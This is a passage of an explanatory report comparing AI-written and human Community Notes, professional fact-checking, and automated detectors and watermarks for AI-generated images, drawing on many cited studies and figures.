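### Independent comparisons

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts, either before or after the program did.

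Of the notes written by people, 18.0% became Helpful, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes, but the conditions were not equal. The program had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Human notes also received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

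Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings, scored from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful). Their model implies that neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 points higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%, so the overall preference for AI notes was small.

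The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style regulation of online platforms, found a much larger gap in *AI Writers on Community Notes*. From September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of 31,464 AI notes became Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. This comparison is less fair than Li and Bakker's because the notes concern different posts. AI note writers see only posts that users have questioned, while people can also write about obscure posts that will never attract ten ratings. About 18% of the human notes argued that the post was not misleading, and X doesn't intend such notes for the public.

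In R Street's data, raters took about as long to decide on AI notes (a median of 6.0 hours) as on human ones (6.3 hours). AI can therefore shorten the delay mainly by writing the note earlier. The Community Writer often does this, but Li and Bakker's program usually did not.

Both studies found that AI note writers too often correct things that need no correction. Raters gave "note not needed" as the reason in 50.6% of the Not Helpful ratings of AI notes that R Street examined, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker's program sometimes treated jokes, satire and opinions as factual claims. Many AI-generated pictures are jokes too, so this weakness could waste a lot of raters' time.

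Neither study checked the notes against the facts. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who were not fully satisfied called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% versus 22.6% of the time). They praised the AI notes' sources more often, and those sources were more likely to be established news outlets.

### Images, video and AI-generated media

Raters in Li and Bakker's test preferred AI notes on text, image and video posts, most strongly on text. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The program had no reverse image search and could not read Google's SynthID watermark, and Li and Bakker suggest adding both. These tools might considerably improve its notes on posts about AI-generated content.

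R Street reports that AI note writers labelled the post as manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people, and attributes the difference to AI's "natural advantage" at detecting such media. However, the writers choose these labels themselves, so a program that wrongly called authentic videos fake would also raise the figure. Miller and colleagues give no separate results for images or video, and nobody appears to have measured how often AI note writers correctly judge whether an image or video is AI-generated.

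AI-written corrections can be wrong about authentic footage. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and an AI account proposed a Community Note saying the footage was from 2017. The video was new, according to CJR. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on one in a post that was later deleted. The account eventually corrected itself. It was the most prolific writer on Community Notes that autumn, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025).

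### An election bot that could not read official websites

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, DiResta built an AI note writer for election rumours. It looks for note requests, searches for evidence and writes drafts, using several models that check one another's work. DiResta approves each draft before it goes to raters.

The bot's main difficulty was getting access to the facts. State and local government websites and social media platforms often block automated visitors. If an election official explains an incident on Facebook, a person can read the explanation, but the bot may not have access to it until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. DiResta could pay for access to posts on X, or for Grok, which can search them. X's engineers have both for free, so the Community Writer can produce drafts on a scale few volunteers could afford, even though it uses the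 same public interface as its competitors.

Some facts are not online when a rumour starts. If a video seems to show a poll worker destroying ballots, somebody has to find out what happened, and the officials who know are busy on election day. A fully AI-generated video may be easier for a bot to debunk, because a watermark or the first upload can reveal its origin before anyone has investigated the supposed event. But if the video is authentic and people dispute what it shows, someone still has to call the polling station, even with better software.

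More notes do not guarantee more corrections on divisive subjects. In October 2026, when AI was writing most of the notes rated Helpful, the company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of a sample of false posts about the US midterms (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)).

### Grok as evidence

In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok by linking to its account on X, compared with 0.4% of AI-written notes. This count misses notes that mention an answer from Grok, ChatGPT or another chatbot without a link. There seems to be no reliable figure for all chatbots combined.

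The low figure for AI notes also understates how much they depend on Grok. Grok gathered the evidence for every note in Li and Bakker's test, but the notes linked to the pages it found. This is better for readers, who can open a Reuters report and judge it for themselves, though they still can't see which sources Grok missed.

A link to Grok's answer is weak evidence, particularly soon after an event. During the Los Angeles ballot rumour, some notes simply said that Grok had confirmed the false claim. DiResta describes how Grok at first called the result anomalous, though it also said the data might be incomplete, and contradicted the rumour only once corrections were available online. In the first hours, a chatbot that searches X may find little except the rumour. At least one note that relied on Grok received Not Helpful status from raters.

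### How much people still decide

X defends AI note writers by arguing that people still decide which notes are approved. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the system, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. Raters have also stopped some obvious errors, including a draft CJR found that was written during Donald Trump's second term and claimed his presidency had ended in January 2021. A good AI-written note is clearly better than no note for someone looking at a fake picture.

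DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given to its users. X's six accounts produced more than 90% of all AI-written notes in September 2026, which became clear only when X published its paper and code. Before then, R Street had described the most productive AI note writers as the work of small operators, often individuals.

Raters can only judge notes that have already been written, so when a single company's software selects most of the posts and drafts most of the notes, volunteers have less influence over what gets corrected and how. They can still write their own notes, and many do, according to Miller and colleagues' figures.

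Writers who rely on the same model are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each writer wrongly calls 5% of authentic pictures AI-generated. Two people who judge independently will both be wrong about 0.25% of the pictures (5% of 5%). Two accounts that use the same model may both be wrong about nearly 5%, and their matching notes will look like independent confirmation.

Something similar could happen within the Community Writer, where one version of Grok checks notes written by other versions. If all of them mistake a shadow for a sixth finger, as Grok did with the Netanyahu video, the check may let the error through. A rater who asks Grok for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer. The bridging algorithm would not catch the error if raters on both sides relied on Grok. How often this happens is unknown.

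In February 2026, X also tried giving people a larger part in AI-written notes by introducing Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Suggestions improved the notes, especially those that challenged the main claim. Some contributors used the suggestion box to object to AI in Community Notes altogether.

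Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone. One likely reason is a shortage of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions, which is usually too few to reach Helpful status. Each revision also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

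## Group checking compared with professional fact-checkers

A Community Note is shown to ordinary users when enough raters agree on it, whereas editors decide what a professional fact-checking organisation publishes. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) divides professional fact-checking into four steps: choosing a claim, collecting evidence, reaching a verdict and writing an article, which editors review several times.

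Lead Stories followed these steps with the picture of Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and nine business leaders raising their glasses. An X user had posted it on 25 September 2026 and told people who struggled to afford food to remember it. The site linked to an archived copy of the post, which would survive if the author deleted the original. It then named everyone in the picture and looked for an event it could show. The same people were on the expected guest list for a White House dinner the day before the post, so the scene was plausible.

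OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark, which indicated that the picture came from OpenAI's generator. A detector from the company Hive rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Image searches on three engines found no credible source. The article, published on 28 September, includes screenshots and links so that readers can repeat most of the steps.

Checking a video takes more work than checking a still image, because the fact-checker has to search for separate frames and examine the sound. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* (2026) deals with an AI-generated video that people shared as footage of a real flood.

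A forum member could use most of the tools that professional fact-checkers use. Professionals use them more consistently and publish their evidence, but they face the same risk of error from the tools. In October 2026, Full Fact reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

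Most of the comparisons below concern misinformation of every kind. Only the Dutch experiment near the end tests corrections of AI-generated pictures.

### Accuracy

Early research tested whether ordinary people could replace professionals by pooling their judgements. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) reviews several attempts. In 2010, the Truthsquad project asked the public for evidence on controversial claims, and its organisers concluded that amateurs and professionals could produce reliable results together. In 2019, Pennycook and Rand asked laypeople to rate news sources. The average ratings were very useful when they gave equal weight to both political sides, though not as good as fact-checkers' ratings.

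Later results were mixed. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2021 experiment in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professionals on contested political news. In another experiment that year, ordinary people judging popular news stories did worse than professionals. Researchers can recruit a balanced crowd, but a forum or family chat is limited to its existing members. The participants in these experiments also judged news stories and sources, not synthetic video.

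The best evidence on published notes comes from a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. Reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist judged a random sample of 205 Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, 97% were accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Allowing for chance, the true share of accurate notes was probably between 94% and 99%.

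These notes had already passed X's rating system, so the result is weak evidence about the notes that failed. Some of those may be wrong, but many may be accurate. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had not gained enough agreement for publication. The 97% figure also doesn't cover false posts that nobody corrected.

Vaccines are also an unusually easy subject to check. Contributors can cite trials, safety records and health agencies, and 49% of the sampled notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research. Someone who suspects that a video of a flood is AI-generated may find nothing written about it and may have to rely on visual details or a detector. High accuracy on vaccines therefore can't be assumed to apply to synthetic media.

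Zhao and Naaman found a similar figure when they compared the verdicts of volunteers at Cofacts in Taiwan with those of two professional sites, MyGoPen and Taiwan FactCheck Center. The verdicts matched on 317 of the 321 claims (98.8%) that volunteers had judged before the professionals did.

The volunteers' agreement with the professionals is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the professionals had rated 309 of the 321 claims false. Answering "false" every time would have matched their ratings in 96.3% of cases. The volunteers also recognised all 12 claims that the professionals rated true, which is better evidence of skill but a very small sample. One volunteer wrote 222 of the 363 answers examined, so the result partly reflects that person's ability.

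The four disagreements were mostly minor. In one, both sides were right about a weather warning but answered at different times. In another, the volunteer confirmed that a medical technology existed, while MyGoPen asked a hospital and learned that it did not have the technology. Getting such an answer takes a phone call or an email, and an institution is more likely to reply to a known organisation than to an anonymous volunteer.

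Professional verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging volunteers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites research in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed only 59.3% of the time. Zhao and Naaman's agreement rate was much higher, partly because they kept only claims with a clear verdict of true or false. When a claim is less clear-cut, a volunteer who disagrees with one professional may agree with another.

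### Speed

Zhao and Naaman also measured whether Cofacts or professional fact-checkers answered first. They matched requests on Cofacts with professional articles on the same claim and timed the responses from when somebody sent the request to Cofacts. In 879 cases, neither professional site had published an article by then.

| | Volunteers first | Same day | Professionals first |
|---|---|---|---|
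| At least one side answered within 24 hours | 502 | 168 | 25 |
| Both sides took longer | 116 | 28 | 40 |

Volunteers were at least a day ahead in 70% of cases and professionals in 7%. The paper's text lists 754 cases in which volunteers came first, presumably by splitting many of the same-day cases by the hour. Professionals did better on claims that took both groups more than a day, coming first in 22% of those compared with 4% of the others. The slower claims were probably harder ones, for which experience and contacts matter more.

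The method favours the volunteers because it times both groups from when the claim reaches the volunteers, and the professionals may not have heard of it until later. The comparison also leaves out every claim that only one side answered, and a volunteer's short reply takes less time than an edited article. Even so, the volunteers' lead is too large for these differences to explain easily, and it remained when Zhao and Naaman excluded the nine most active accounts.

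Volunteers were fastest when they could reuse professional work. Their median response time was 17 minutes when a fact-check already existed, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the claim. The existing fact-check may not account for the whole difference, because easy claims may attract both volunteers and professionals.

The data end in 2021 and cover only text. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite a study of US election rumours that found a median of four days between a narrative's first appearance and a professional fact-check. A first Helpful note typically takes only about 15 hours, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a rumour can circulate for days before someone writes the post that gets the note.

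Professionals may also lose most of their time before they start checking. The pages linked in Lead Stories' article were archived between 15:24 and 21:15 UTC on 28 September, so the site seems to have checked the picture in about six hours, but by then the post was already three days old. A community whose members see the picture on the first day has a large advantage over an organisation that has to find it first.

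### Which posts they choose

In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022) examined 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked during the pilot of Community Notes. They compared the accounts that posted these tweets with those in an older collection of rumours that professional organisations had checked. The accounts in the volunteer-checked group had on average about 40 times as many followers, and 49% were verified, compared with 2% in the professionally checked group.

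Volunteers mostly check what appears in their own feeds, where popular accounts appear more often, so they may miss an AI-generated picture that spreads through many small accounts, even if its total audience is large. Professionals tend to start with a claim, which hundreds of small accounts may be repeating. The pilot took place later, when accounts had had longer to gain followers. This exaggerates the contrast in follower counts but is unlikely to explain a factor of 40.

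The evidence that the two groups cover different topics is weaker. In Taiwan, Zhao and Naaman found that professionals gave relatively more attention to health and international affairs, and volunteers to fraud messages and local politics. However, the overall mixes of topics did not differ significantly in two statistical tests. The two groups rarely covered the same claim, which is the clearest sign that their priorities differed. About 10% of Cofacts' entries on COVID-19 had a matching professional article, compared with less than 2% of those on politics and parties.

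AI-generated content accounts for nearly a quarter of what professional fact-checkers at Full Fact review, according to the organisation's *What's the harm?* (2026). Ordinary users seem to question the authenticity of pictures less often. Wack and Warren collected requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok whether a post was true. About 5% of the answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% disputed a factual claim.

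These shares have different denominators, because Full Fact counts what it checked, while Wack and Warren counted what people doubted, including accurate posts. Convincing AI-generated pictures would be missing from Wack and Warren's count, because people don't ask about pictures they believe. Professionals who look for fakes systematically could find some of them.

### Meta's change of policy and the coverage of notes

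Until 2025, Meta responded to misinformation in the United States by paying professionals to check posts. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes the programme, which began in December 2016. If fact-checkers rated a post false, partly false or altered, Meta attached their article and showed the post to fewer people.

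In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its US partnership with fact-checkers, whom he called "too politically biased", and switch to notes written by users. Unlike a fact-checker's rating under the old system, a note on Meta's apps does not reduce a post's reach.

For *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis (2026) tested Community Notes as a replacement for professional fact-checking by looking for notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about childhood vaccination, the health benefits of nicotine pouches, and cheating in New York's mayoral election.

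Meta replied that its notes system now labels twice as many posts a day as its US fact-checking programme did, and that the system is newer than X's and needs time. Both can be right, because Meta counted labelled posts, while Mantzarlis counted how many of one organisation's targets received notes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fact-checkers used to label 100 posts a day and volunteers now put notes on 200. If only three of those 200 are posts the fact-checkers would have labelled, twice as many posts have labels, but 97 of the original 100 no longer do. Whether users are better off depends on how harmful and how widely seen the two sets of posts are, which these counts don't measure. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that she worries the most important and divisive claims go without notes.

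Mantzarlis's test measures volunteers against the posts that professionals chose to check, so it gives volunteers no credit for catching false posts that AFP overlooked. Professionals could score just as badly if they were measured against the volunteers' choices. In Taiwan, Zhao and Naaman found a match on Cofacts for 46.4% of professional articles, but a professional match for only 2.4% of the volunteers' fact-checks. Their software missed some matches, so the real overlap was larger, but most of the volunteers' fact-checks had no professional counterpart.

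Posts that users themselves doubt provide a standard that neither group checkers nor professional fact-checkers chose. Wack and Warren found 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok to check. Of these, 15.6% had at least one proposed note and 3.3% had a visible one. Popular posts were more likely to have notes, and the posts with a visible note had 5.3% of all the likes in the sample. Among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true, and many of those needed no correction, so the 3.3% figure does not measure how many false posts received a visible note.

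If people wrongly accuse an authentic video of being AI-generated, a fact-checker can publish an article confirming that it is real. On X, notes defending a post stay hidden, so contributors can only correct the posts making the accusation. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of these hidden notes on the questioned posts. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims, however. One study found that only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of Snopes's were true or mostly true.

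### How much notes depend on professional work

Volunteers often cite professional fact-checks, so the two groups are not independent alternatives. Borenstein and colleagues examined the links in 664,000 English-language notes written up to January 2025. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes rated Helpful and 1% among those rated Not Helpful.

Stewart and colleagues found less reliance on professional fact-checkers than Borenstein and colleagues did. Of 671,358 notes written in all languages between September 2024 and June 2025, 3.2% cited a fact-checker accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network. The share was the same among English notes, so language does not explain the difference between the studies. Borenstein and colleagues used a broader definition of a fact-checking source, which included any web address containing a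 phrase such as "fact-check", and left out notes defending a post.

Of the notes that cited accredited fact-checkers, 12.7% became Helpful, compared with 8.1% of the others. Part of this advantage may come from the claims rather than the source, because a professional article exists only if someone has already established the facts, and raters may agree more easily on such claims.

If professional fact-checks disappeared, the direct loss of Helpful notes would be modest. In Stewart and colleagues' data, notes citing fact-checks made up about 5% of all Helpful notes. If contributors had written the same notes with other sources, and those notes had been rated Helpful at the ordinary rate of 8.1%, the number of Helpful notes would have fallen by about 2%. This calculation doesn't include indirect dependence, as when a contributor learns from a fact-check that a picture is fake but cites the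 original photograph.

The loss would also be uneven. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes citing fact-checks were twice as likely as others to deal with a conspiracy theory or broader false narrative, and more likely to concern health, science or scams. A volunteer can correct a wrong date with one link, but debunking a theory about a secret vaccine programme may take days of research. Twenty-four languages have only one accredited fact-checking organisation that writes primarily in them. Three-quarters of the Norwegian notes that cited a fact-checker used the only Norwegian one.

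Corrections of AI-generated pictures may depend less on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that contributors can often debunk misleading media by showing an example, such as the original image, without citing a fact-check. A picture's first upload serves the same purpose if it carries an AI label. When nobody can find an original or a labelled upload, the contributor may need a professional's forensic analysis. The tiplines that serve private chats depend on professionals even more.

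Meta's decision puts this work at risk because the company was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checkers in 2024. Stewart and colleagues report that only 26.7% of the network's accredited organisations received no money from Meta. In a survey by the network, 30% of organisations expected to publish less because of the decision, and 8% thought they might close. Many have since cut staff, though Meta has so far ended the partnership only in the United States.

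The effect of having fewer professional fact-checks could also be hard to detect. A contributor who finds no professional article may write a weaker note or none at all, and data on existing notes don't show what that person would have written with one. Comparing notes in different languages before and after a fact-checking organisation closes would give a better estimate of the effect.

### Whether people trust notes more

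Supporters of community notes argue that people who distrust fact-checkers will listen to other users. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites research in which people across the political spectrum found notes more trustworthy than labels from professional fact-checkers.

Borenstein and colleagues describe the same research in more detail. Participants in the United States compared notes that explained why a post was misleading with short flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers", so they may have preferred the notes because of the explanations, regardless of who wrote them. A flag saying that other users had checked the post also did worse than a note, which supports this reading.

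Readers rate fact-checks by volunteers and professionals about equally when they don't know who wrote them. Zhao and Naaman asked native speakers to rate fact-checks from Cofacts and the professional sites without telling them the source. The volunteers' texts scored almost as high as the professionals' for objectivity and persuasiveness, and slightly higher for clarity.

Martel and Rand reported in 2024 that fact-checkers' warning labels are effective even for people who distrust fact-checkers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a review of 30 studies in which fact-checks changed political beliefs by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest amount.

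### An experiment with AI-generated pictures

To isolate the effect of who issues a correction, researchers have to keep its wording the same. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) did this in an experiment with 1,018 people, representative of the Dutch population, reported in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

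The researchers used Grok to create ten pictures, each with a false caption. Five exaggerated the effects of climate change, for instance by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five spread false stories about refugees. The researchers used a pretest to remove pictures that were too obviously fake or too convincing.

Each participant saw one picture in a mock social media post. One group saw no correction, and the others saw a label attributed to AI, to independent fact-checkers or to readers who had "added context", as on X. All three labels said the picture was made with AI and the claim was misleading. Participants then rated the picture's credibility and their belief in the claim from 1 to 7.

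| Correction | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-check label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The group that saw no label had the highest averages, and the group that saw the community note had the lowest. But the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant for either measure, so they could be due to chance. The experiment gives no good evidence that a community note works better than a fact-check label, or that any of the labels works across both topics. It also doesn't prove that the labels are useless, since a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

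The results differed by topic. For the refugee pictures, belief in the claim averaged 2.56 with a community note and 3.31 without a correction, a statistically significant difference. No other difference between groups was significant, including the one between the community note and the fact-check label. For the climate pictures, no label had a significant effect in the planned analysis.

The community note reduced the credibility of the refugee pictures most among people with strong anti-immigration views and people with little trust in fact-checkers. This fits the argument that notes can reach people whom professionals cannot. However, people with anti-immigration views also found the pictures more credible to begin with, which left more room for a correction to work. Weikmann and colleagues mention an American experiment on COVID-19 posts in which notes were particularly ineffective for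 people on the right, so the Dutch pattern may not hold elsewhere.

In an unplanned analysis, Weikmann and colleagues found signs that the fact-check label made the climate pictures less credible and that the AI label reduced belief in the claims about refugees. Researchers who run many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm these results.

The design also left out most of the differences between the real systems. Every participant in the label groups saw a correction immediately, whereas on a real platform many people see the post before the note appears or never see a note. The labels did not explain how anyone had identified the picture as AI-generated, though a good note or fact-check would. If such an explanation is what persuades people, the choice between volunteers and professionals matters mainly because it determines who finds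 the evidence and how soon.

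## Group checking compared with automated detectors and watermarks

Software can check a picture within seconds of its posting, before any volunteer or professional has looked for evidence. It can run a detector or look for a watermark or other provenance signal. A group member may call either method "the AI test", but the two fail in different ways.

### How developers train a detector

To train a detector, developers start with a large set of images they know to be real or AI-generated. The detector is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, that turns each image into a score between 0 and 1. Software compares each score with the right answer and calculates a penalty. With the usual formula, an AI-generated image that scores 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 gets 2.30. The software then adjusts the numbers to reduce the total penalty and repeats the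 process. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, went through their training images 150 times.

The detector applies filters that bring out fine texture, differences between neighbouring pixels and relationships between colours, rather than counting fingers as a person might. It also measures repeating patterns across the whole image. People cannot see most of these traces.

A detector can also learn to rely on incidental differences between the real and AI-generated images in its training data. If all the real images were JPEGs and the AI-generated ones were not, the detector could score well just by recognising JPEGs. Ding and colleagues therefore saved every image as a JPEG, removed its metadata and paired AI-generated images with real ones of similar subjects.

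Their detector calls an image AI-generated if it scores above 0.5. The score depends on the training images, half of which were AI-generated, so 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% probability and may mean little for a picture from a new generator. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs of images, one real and one from a particular generator, and found that one detector gave the AI-generated image the higher score about 92% of the time. But it caught only 35% of that generator's images at the 0.5 cut-off, because its scores were mostly in the right order but too low.

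### New generators and repeated compression

A detector works best on output from generators like those it was trained on. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors, without retraining them, on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Most were right about half the time, no better than chance, and three missed at least 99.8% of the AI-generated images.

Retraining on 12,660 of the new images helped a lot. The researchers' own detector reached 88.5% accuracy on the rest of the collection, but only about 70% and 68% on two other recent collections. Another retrained detector caught 94% of the AI-generated images in one of those collections but also flagged 90% of the real ones. Part of what a detector learns evidently applies only to the collection it was trained on.

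In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), three of the detectors tested without retraining were much less accurate on images from OpenAI's recent GPT-Image-2 than on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.3 | Midjourney v6.1 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 81.6% | 63.5% | 50.4% |
| SPAI | 84.8% | 71.5% | 62.9% |
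| B-Free | 98.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |

Platforms make the problem worse when they compress uploads to save space. Compression discards fine detail, including many of the traces, and adds its own patterns. Gushchin and colleagues put images through chains of up to five changes, such as compression, blur and noise. On the hardest processed images, the best detector without retraining gave an AI-generated image a higher score than a real one in only 55% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best retrained detector did so in 75%. Repeated recompression made detection less accurate even at its mildest setting, which is a problem for anyone testing a picture that has passed through several chat groups.

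Compression mainly made specialised detectors miss more AI-generated images. After processing, a vision-language model, a general AI model that accepts pictures as well as text, missed fewer AI-generated images but flagged more real ones. A member who shows an AI assistant a much-forwarded photograph may therefore be more likely to get a false alarm than someone who shows it the original file.

### The test on pictures with Community Notes

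Chrysidis and colleagues tested the same three detectors and three vision-language models on pictures that had circulated on X. They took the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 labelled AI-generated in CONVEX and added an equal number labelled miscaptioned, matched by year, to represent authentic pictures. The last column below, calculated from their recall and false positive rates, shows how often a tool would be right when it calls a picture AI-generated if only 5% of the pictures were.

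| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accusations right at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% | 8% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% | 8% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% | 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% | 16% |

The general models were more accurate than the specialised detectors, though Chrysidis and colleagues note that some of the images may have been in the general models' training data. Every system caught a smaller share of AI-generated images over time. RINE's recall fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 54%. Gemma's recall fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates stayed about the same, so accuracy fell because the systems missed more AI-generated images.

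This test cannot show whether detectors are better than the crowd, because the "true" labels came from the crowd's notes. If a contributor wrongly called a photograph AI-generated, a detector that correctly classified it as real would be marked wrong. The notes would score close to 100% because they would be graded against themselves. Detectors also got no credit for catching AI-generated pictures that nobody had noticed, since every picture in the test had a note.

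The labels could also exaggerate the decline. If contributors became more suspicious, as the members of r/RealOrAI did, they would have labelled more authentic pictures as AI-generated, and detectors would seem to miss more fakes. But much of the decline is probably real, because the results for individual generators, which don't depend on notes, also show the same three detectors were less accurate on recent generators.

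Gemma's result deserves extra caution because Gemma 3 also helped label the dataset. In the test it was given only the image, but if the look of the image had influenced its labels, the test would partly have measured its agreement with its own labels.

All three general models date from 2025, and current assistants may do better. Gushchin and colleagues tested some newer models. The best vision-language model on difficult unprocessed images, a version of Qwen3-VL, ranked a random pair correctly 73% of the time. Its score fell to 56% on processed images, where a version of Gemma 4 did best at 62%.

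Most of the specialised detectors in these tests are research software, and commercial products may perform differently. EBU (2026), an overview by the European Broadcasting Union, reports mixed results from a demonstration version of Nvidia's new video detector. A commercial detector such as Hive may rate a single picture 99.9% likely to be AI-generated, but that score doesn't mean the product is right 99.9% of the time.

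### Why the forum and the detectors cannot be ranked

The accuracies of r/RealOrAI (72%) and GPT-5-mini (70%) are not directly comparable because the two judged different pictures. Submitters to the forum may have chosen pictures to fool people, while the model's test pictures came from X and had already attracted someone's suspicion. The forum also judged videos and could discuss each item for hours, whereas the model saw one image without its caption. All of the forum's posts date from May 2025 or later, but half of the model's test images were from 2023 and 2024, when detectors did better.

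The mix of real and AI-generated items matters too. The table assumes that the forum and GPT-5-mini keep their measured error rates as the share of AI-generated items changes.

| Share of items that are AI-generated | Forum's accuracy | GPT-5-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 83% |
| 42%, as on the forum | 72% | 72% |
| 50%, as in the test on X images | 73% | 70% |
| 90% | 78% | 58% |

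The forum performs better when AI-generated items are common because it catches more of them, and GPT-5-mini does better when they are rare because it wrongly flags fewer genuine items. This comparison does not account for the difficulty of the pictures.

A fair comparison would need items whose origin the researchers know independently of the crowd's judgement. They could commission photographs, generate images of the same subjects with current models, and send all of them through WhatsApp or X to reproduce the usual compression. They would then give the same items, with the same captions, to individuals, groups that can discuss them, specialised detectors and AI assistants. The researchers would fix each detector's cut-off in advance and compare recall at the same false positive rate, so that the proportion of AI-generated items doesn't affect the comparison.

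New photographs have no earlier copies online, so the study would also need older pictures with a publication history. Without these, groups could not use their best evidence, a picture's provenance. The study should let only some groups search, to show how much searching adds. It should also compare how long each method takes, because a forum that needs 12 hours to match a detector's accuracy is less useful for a breaking story.

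Researchers would need roughly 1,300 items for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 72% and 67% accuracy. They would need fewer if all methods judged the same items. They would also have to repeat the study as new generators appear.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

A provenance signal avoids some of these problems because the software looks for something a company deliberately added. Google DeepMind's SynthID subtly changes the pixels of an image or video, or the frequencies of a recording, in a pattern that matching software can find. Content Credentials are metadata attached to a file that describe its origin and edits. A cryptographic signature identifies who issued them and lets software check that nobody has tampered with them.

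OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both metadata and watermarks. Metadata can carry more detail, but uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove it. A watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive these changes.

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Forum members can upload a suspicious file to check it for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is coming. The website limits daily use and bans automated bulk checking, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, so a busy group could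 not use a bot to screen every picture.

#### What a positive result proves

If the website finds a watermark, an AI tool that uses SynthID very probably generated or edited the file. Rijo cites a 2025 paper in which DeepMind's researchers tested a version of the watermark made for outside partners. Under the worst changes they tried, their software found 99.72% of the watermarks, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are Google's own figures, and the public website may perform differently.

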